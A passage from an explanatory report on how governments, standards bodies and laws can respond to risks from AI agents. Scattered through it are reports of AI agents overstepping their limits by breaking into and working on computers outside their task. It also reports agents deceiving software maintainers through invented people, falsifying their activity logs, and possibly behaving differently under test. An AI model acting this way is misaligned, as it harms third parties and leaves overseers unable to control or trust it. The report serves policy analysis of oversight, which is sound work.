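| The institute is dependent | Whether AISI's findings become milder when access is at stake | Whether the state should be able to demand a private company's models |
| Competition comes first | Whether testing delays releases, and how far ahead each country is | How much risk to accept in return for a lead |

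Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, declined to sign the scientists' letter because he thought the incidents of 2026 mainly reflected engineering mistakes rather than an existential risk from AI, according to Infostart. David Robinson, who led the drafting of OpenAI's framework for dangerous capabilities before leaving the company, also blames human error. But he thinks such errors are typical of how fast the laboratories work and are the reason to demand the layers of protection found in aviation and nuclear power. Better investigation of the incidents would not settle their disagreement, which is mostly about how much protection people should build against mistakes that they expect to continue.

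Views on what government should do about AI already differed widely before agents became capable. Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, told a committee of the US Congress that existing agencies could in principle handle most AI issues. His main exception was a system that would predictably kill millions of people, which no part of government had clear authority to stop. In May 2024, 25 leading scientists called for fast-acting expert institutions with far larger budgets, and for risk assessments that governments could enforce (University of Oxford, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, 2024). They contrasted the US AI Safety Institute's $10 million a year with the Food and Drug Administration's $6.7 billion. The institute's budget has hardly changed since.

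On Alstott's view, an institute should prioritise agents only to the extent that they could contribute to a catastrophe. That would favour work on cyberattacks, research agents and loss of control rather than on everyday hijacking. Someone who thinks the state should protect people from any serious harm that a market leaves unchecked would also want the institute to work on cases like the traveller whose hijacked assistant gives away their savings. AISI's three factors fit either view, because the institute has never specified how severe or widespread a harm must be to qualify.

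## What governments can do with the findings

If AISI or its American counterpart finds a dangerous fault in an agent, it has no power to block the agent's release or make anyone fix the fault. The effect of a finding therefore depends on who hears about it and what they are willing or obliged to do.

Suppose AISI tests an unreleased model and finds that, in 20 of 100 runs, an agent built on it keeps working on other people's computers after learning that they are outside its task. This invented finding could lead to action in several ways:

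1. AISI tells the developer privately. This is usually the quickest way to get a fault fixed, because only the developer can retrain the model. But the developer is free to release the model unchanged.
2. AISI tells the security agencies. The NCSC can warn likely victims and advise them on their defences, but it is an adviser and not a regulator.
3. AISI publishes the result. Customers can then refuse to buy the product, and MPs can ask questions. Nobody can count on publication, though, as the American centre found when officials told it to stop publishing its assessments in June.
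4. A standards body turns the finding into good practice, for example that an agent's passwords should work only on a fixed list of computers. A voluntary standard binds nobody by itself, but a customer can write it into a contract.
5. A regulator orders the developer to change the model, or fines it. The European Commission can now do this to the developers of general-purpose models. Britain has no such law for frontier models.

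### The American route through standards

The US government has relied mainly on standards. In January 2026, CAISI opened a consultation on the security of agents, which ran until 9 March. NIST particularly invited replies from developers, organisations that deploy agents and computer security researchers. It asked about threats, defences, how to assess agents, how to limit and monitor where they work, and where government help was most urgent. The notice said only that the replies "may inform" the centre's work.

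CAISI did not wait for the replies. On 17 February it launched a programme to develop standards for agents, which NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) divides into three "pillars":

- *Industry-led standards.* NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines for industry to build on. It also works with other agencies to keep the United States in a leading position on international standards bodies.
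- *Community-led protocols.* A protocol is a set of shared rules that lets different programs exchange messages. NIST tries to remove obstacles to agents working together, and the National Science Foundation pays for work on the security of open-source protocols.
- *Research.* NIST studies how an agent can prove its identity, and develops security tests whose results would help customers compare agents.

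None of this lets the government compel a developer to do anything. The programme's main purpose is to get people to use agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* warns of "stunted adoption" if people lack confidence in agents, and mentions cementing American dominance in the technology.

Making agents safer often helps adoption, because a company that fears hijacking will not buy an agent. The two goals are more likely to conflict when the harm falls on someone other than the buyer. In July, AISI's agent tried to deceive two software maintainers who were not customers of anyone involved. A programme designed to win customers' confidence would give their interests less weight.

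### What the replies can and cannot show

In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (NIST AI 800-5), Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report that commenters widely agreed that agents bring new security threats, that worries about those threats are holding back adoption, and that established cybersecurity practices still apply but need adapting. Commenters wanted the government to give guidance on putting defences in place, help organisations share information, and promote standards.

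*Securing AI Agent Systems* (Wallsten and Lam, 2026), a review for the Technology Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, describes the 80 or more substantive comments in more detail. Respondents most often asked NIST to extend its existing frameworks to cover agents instead of creating new ones. They generally considered hijacking the biggest threat. Several also wanted the need for human approval to depend on the stakes. Docusign, which sells software for signing contracts, described an agent renewing a $1 million contract with no one checking.

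This evidence shows the views of organisations that chose to reply, and they are not a representative sample of the people agents affect. Someone who loses their savings because an assistant was hijacked is unlikely to read technical notices in the Federal Register. Wallsten and Lam list about 70 respondents, most of them companies or trade associations, with a few university groups and one privacy regulator, from California. The list omits at least one respondent, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that submitted *NIST RFI Response*.

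NIST's questions also shaped the replies. It asked how far security threats were holding back adoption, so it is less surprising that so many respondents mentioned this effect. It told them to leave out the use of agents for cyberattacks, so the replies are little evidence of how much that worried them. The deadline was also four months before the incidents of July 2026, and knowing about those incidents might have changed some answers.

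Many respondents sell what they recommended. Okta, which sells software for managing digital identities, wanted agents to have "first-class digital identities". Such advice may still be right, but the conflict of interest is a reason to give more weight to respondents who argued against their own commercial interests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, argued that a model's own resistance to hijacking is insufficient and that at least one fixed control should sit outside the model. Its members would presumably prefer to tell customers that their models are safe by themselves. The forum's argument also fits the results of the hijacking competitions.

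Even a voluntary standard can be hard for a company to ignore. Wallsten and Lam point out that a court may use a NIST standard to judge whether a company took reasonable care, and that government buyers and insurers may insist on it. This pressure to comply could also entrench the wrong design. If NIST chose one firm's system for identifying agents, every competitor would have to build around it, even if a better one came along later.

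### Advice from the Five Eyes agencies

On 1 May 2026, six security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued joint guidance on AI agents, according to the American cybersecurity agency CISA (2026).

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) advises organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. It also suggests checking whether a repetitive task needs an agent at all, since simplifying or dropping the task may be safer.

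The guidance groups the risks under five headings: privileges, design and configuration, behaviour, structure, and accountability. In one of its examples, an organisation gives a purchasing agent wide access to its finances, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once, when it installs the agent. An attacker then takes over a minor tool the agent uses and can change contracts and approve payments through it, while the records show only a trusted agent doing its usual work.

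The advice from CISA and the National Security Agency to keep agents to low-risk tasks is stricter than current practice. Most of the action tools in Stein's catalogue support medium-stakes work, and some move money. The advice also fits poorly with the American standards programme, which CAISI had launched ten weeks earlier to get agents widely adopted. The two policies could be reconciled if better standards made more tasks low-risk, but the two agencies considered the existing standards immature.

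Like NIST's guidelines, the advice is not binding, but a government can apply it to its own departments. This is quicker than passing a law and covers some of the systems the public depends on most.

### What European and state law can compel

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts legal duties on companies that supply general-purpose models in Europe. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model directly or through outside experts, and require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

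Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million. The developer in the example could legally refuse a request from AISI, but could be fined for refusing one from the Commission.

A code of practice published in July 2025 gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. It lists cyberattacks and loss of control among the risks they should assess. However, the Act and the code leave several questions about agents open.

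The Act has separate rules for models and for the systems built from them, but no category for agents. One company may train the model, another may build the scaffold, and a third may decide which tools the agent can use. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) note in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that nobody in such a chain sees all of it. The developer knows the model's weaknesses but not how people will use it, and users who know the job may never hear about those weaknesses. If an agent causes harm because of how the parts fit together, it may be hard to say which company broke a rule.

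The Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death or serious damage to property. AISI found no real-world harm from its July incident, so a developer might reasonably conclude that a similar near miss did not count. Many of the developers' duties also apply to models that reach the European market, but OpenAI never intended to release the research model behind most of the Hugging Face intrusion. It is unclear how far the Act covers such a model during testing.

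Some American states have passed their own laws. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety plans and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. Illinois also requires them to undergo audits. A finding from a federal institute might therefore have legal consequences in a state even if the federal government did not act on it.

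### The White House accord

The federal government has preferred to rely on companies' promises. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme that would let the government examine frontier models before release. On 29 September, he and the heads of six technology companies signed a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, and outside scrutiny. Among other things, the controls are meant to stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to computer systems. A committee of each company's board is to review compliance.

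At first the accord had few deadlines. On 3 December, officials met the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) and announced some dates, reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| By 31 December 2026 | Set up the internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce how they will introduce controls to stop models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways" |
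| By 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place, and "aim to" hold a first compliance review by an independent board committee |

These promises address the right problem, since unexpected access to other people's systems is what went wrong in July. But companies face no fine for missing a deadline, and each hires its own auditor. An auditor who reports serious faults may lose the contract, just as AISI could lose access to models. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, though her company sells AI audits and stands to gain from rules about who may carry them out.

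The administration may go further. In October, Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force", led by the Director of National Intelligence, and gave it 120 days to report, until about the start of February 2027. According to TechRadar, its remit includes how AI companies disclose breaches and hacks. It could recommend making disclosure a legal duty, or leave the decision to the companies.

### Britain's position since October

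Britain still has no law written for frontier AI, and the government intends to seek an international agreement before proposing one, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). But it may gain some powers over AI companies through the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. The government proposed a new clause for the bill in mid-October, according to Smith's *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026). The clause would reportedly give ministers broad discretion to inspect AI companies and test their platforms, wherever the companies are based.

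If Parliament passes such a clause, ministers could demand the access that AISI now has to ask for. Enforcing that demand would be harder against a company whose staff and computers are all in California, especially if the American government objected.

The Prime Minister's Office's announcement about the Bill on 30 November did not mention any power to inspect AI developers. It focused on essential services such as health, energy and water, along with data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computers. Serious attacks would have to be reported within 24 hours. Government services may remain outside these rules, as ministers have so far promised only to review whether to include them. Leaving them out would matter because government services are targets, as the November attack on the Department for Work and Pensions shows.

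### Identifying agents and recording what they do

Rules for developers do little about an agent that somebody else has set up badly. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), Alan Chan and his colleagues propose shared technical systems, outside the agents themselves, that link an agent's actions to a responsible person, govern how it deals with others, and help people detect and undo harm. They compare these systems to the protocols that make safe online shopping possible.

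An *agent identifier* is a credential that lets a website or another agent identify the agent it is dealing with and, ideally, who is responsible for it. It helps prevent impersonation and trace harm to its source. If GitHub had required one, the student who challenged AISI's agent would have known at once that he was not arguing with a person.

The main weakness is that an agent can leave out its identifier. AISI's agent invented two people, and it could still have done so under a voluntary scheme. A website could require all visitors to prove that they are either human or a registered agent, but ordinary users would then lose the freedom to be anonymous. Criminals could also steal identifiers. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an attacker who uses a trusted agent's credentials may go unnoticed, because security software looks for unusual behaviour and the agent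 appears to be doing its job.

*Activity logs* record what an agent did, including each tool request and its result. Investigators can use them afterwards to find and examine unsanctioned actions that nobody noticed at the time, but only if somebody has time to read them. Agents can also falsify their records, as some did at OpenAI, so the log should be kept by separate software that the agent cannot alter.

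Detailed logs also create a privacy risk. A complete record of the Lisbon booking would contain the traveller's calendar, passport details and card number. Replies to NIST's consultation described logging standards as underdeveloped, which makes it harder to compare records from different companies.

### Limiting permissions

Limiting an agent's permissions reduces the harm from both hijacking and overstepping, and it does not require understanding the model. The agent in the earlier example could not have kept working on other people's computers if its credentials had never worked there. However, these limits do not stop an agent that is good at breaking into computers.

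The weakness is that people tend to grant agents too much access. Broad access saves them from working out what an agent needs, and avoids complaints when it cannot finish a job. The Five Eyes agencies give the example of a calendar assistant that can read everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. In another example, an agent that installs software updates also has permission to change almost any file. Someone outside the IT department asks it to apply an update and clear the firewall's logs, and the agent does both.

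Permissions also go out of date. Some systems check what an agent may do only once, when it starts, and keep relying on the result after circumstances change. Checking every request is safer but slows the work down. Governments can require checks on every request in the systems they buy, and the security agencies' advice gives officials a reason to do so. For everyone else, pressure to adopt these checks is more likely to come from insurers and courts.

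### Reporting incidents

When an airliner nearly crashes, other airlines can learn from the investigation. Incident reporting for AI agents would let companies learn from each other in the same way, so that one is less likely to repeat another's failure. Anthropic looked for its own incidents only after OpenAI's announcement. A reporting system would make this kind of learning routine.

Incident reporting depends on agreement about what to report. Wallsten and Lam record that Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that existing American definitions of a security incident don't fit cases in which an authorised agent causes harm. An employer may have given the agent valid passwords and permission to use the system, so there is no intruder to report. The two companies raised this in March, before Anthropic had discovered its own incidents.

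Even with a good definition of an incident, companies can report only the incidents they notice. A 72-hour deadline that starts when a company realises it has had an incident would have made no difference during the two months before OpenAI understood its agents' messages. A duty to report also discourages companies from looking closely for incidents, unless the penalty for failing to look is at least as serious as the embarrassment of finding one.

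Reports from victims could fill some of the gaps. The British Bill would require essential services to make them, but victims may not notice an intrusion, as in Anthropic's cases, or be able to tell whether an agent was involved.

### Liability for what an agent does

Liability rules determine who pays when an agent causes harm. They discourage careless use, because someone who expects to pay for an agent's mistakes has a reason to supervise it. They also provide compensation for victims.

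Some cases are fairly simple. If the Lisbon agent buys a ticket for the wrong day, the airline will expect payment. Reed and colleagues mention a United Nations model law on automated contracts that makes the user of an automated system responsible for the deals it makes, unless the other party knew or should have realised that the system was acting in an unintended way. Under this rule, a traveller would have to pay for one mistaken ticket but might not have to pay for 400 tickets for the same seat. A model law has no force until a country adopts it.

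Responsibility for other harms is harder to assign. Reed and colleagues point out that legal responsibility for an employee or a machine has limits, and depends largely on whether somebody could have foreseen the harm and took sensible precautions. If the law treats agents the same way, a user may honestly say that nobody could have predicted what the agent did, because it chose its own method. The main weakness of relying on liability is that the more independent an agent is, the harder it becomes to show that a particular person was at fault.

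Published findings can affect a court case even if no regulator acts on them, because they could weaken a company's defence that its agent's behaviour was unimaginable. After AISI reported that agents given hacking exercises had attacked real people, a company running a similar exercise could hardly make that claim.

Reed and colleagues propose that the user of an agent should remain primarily responsible in regulated fields such as finance. Regulators would also hold developers and others in the chain accountable for risks they create, know about or could prevent. This seems fairer than blaming one party for everything, but it would make cases slower and more expensive because a court or regulator would have to establish what each company knew.

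People who delegate work to other people rely on incentives, supervision and the threat of punishment. In *Governing AI Agents* (2025), the legal scholar Noam Kolt argues that these may not work well on AI agents, whose decisions are hard to interpret and which act at great speed and scale. A fine gives the company that runs an agent a reason to be careful, but it has no direct effect on what the agent does. The company still needs a technical way to control the agent, and it may not have one.

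### The Manchester Compact

National rules cannot cover an agent that one country's company builds, another country's criminals use, and a third country's hospitals suffer from. Burnham's answer is an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he wants leaders to sign at the G20 summit in Manchester. IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* (2026) gives the dates as 27 and 28 November 2027. He has proposed four "guardrails":

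1. AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
3. Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
4. The public can be confident that AI is used for good purposes, such as science and medicine, and kept out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

AISI is due to publish proposals for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami in December 2026. According to The Straits Times, Burnham accepted that the world could not wait until the Manchester summit to act.

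Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek report based on Politico's, says few people know what form the compact will take. Britain would need the agreement of the United States and China. Someone familiar with the government's discussions spoke of building something like a "coalition of the willing", which suggests that the compact might go ahead with fewer countries. According to the report, Britain is expected to avoid any major move in Miami and begin with private talks. WSOC-TV notes that Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails, and most of the leading developers are American. A compact without the United States could still help its members share findings and protect their public services, but it would not cover the companies whose models they most need to examine.

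The guardrails are also much easier to sign than to check. Each would require a different kind of evidence:

| Guardrail | What inspectors would need | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| People can step in | Conduct tests, and trials of whether staff can detect and stop a misbehaving agent | Models may recognise a test and behave differently |
| Developers report risks and incidents | Access to companies' records, to look for incidents they left out | The volume of records, privacy and trade secrets |
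| Independent experts check | Models with their safeguards off, and a say in who the experts are | Companies and their governments can refuse |
| AI is a force for good | A definition that two inspectors would apply in the same way | None exists, and nobody can recall an open-weight model |

Checking the second guardrail, for example, could take a lot of work. In its July review, Anthropic found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs. Inspectors who picked runs at random would have to examine about 55,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one of the six (1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 39% of the total). They could search for suspicious runs instead, but Anthropic's own search missed an incident. Inspectors would also need to know that the company had shown them all the relevant records.

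Inspectors who saw only released products would miss the internal research agents that were the main subject of AISI's letter to Burnham. To check those agents, they would need to be inside the companies while the work was going on, with the right to return without an invitation. METR has had temporary access of this kind at OpenAI and Anthropic, which the companies agreed to and could decline to renew.
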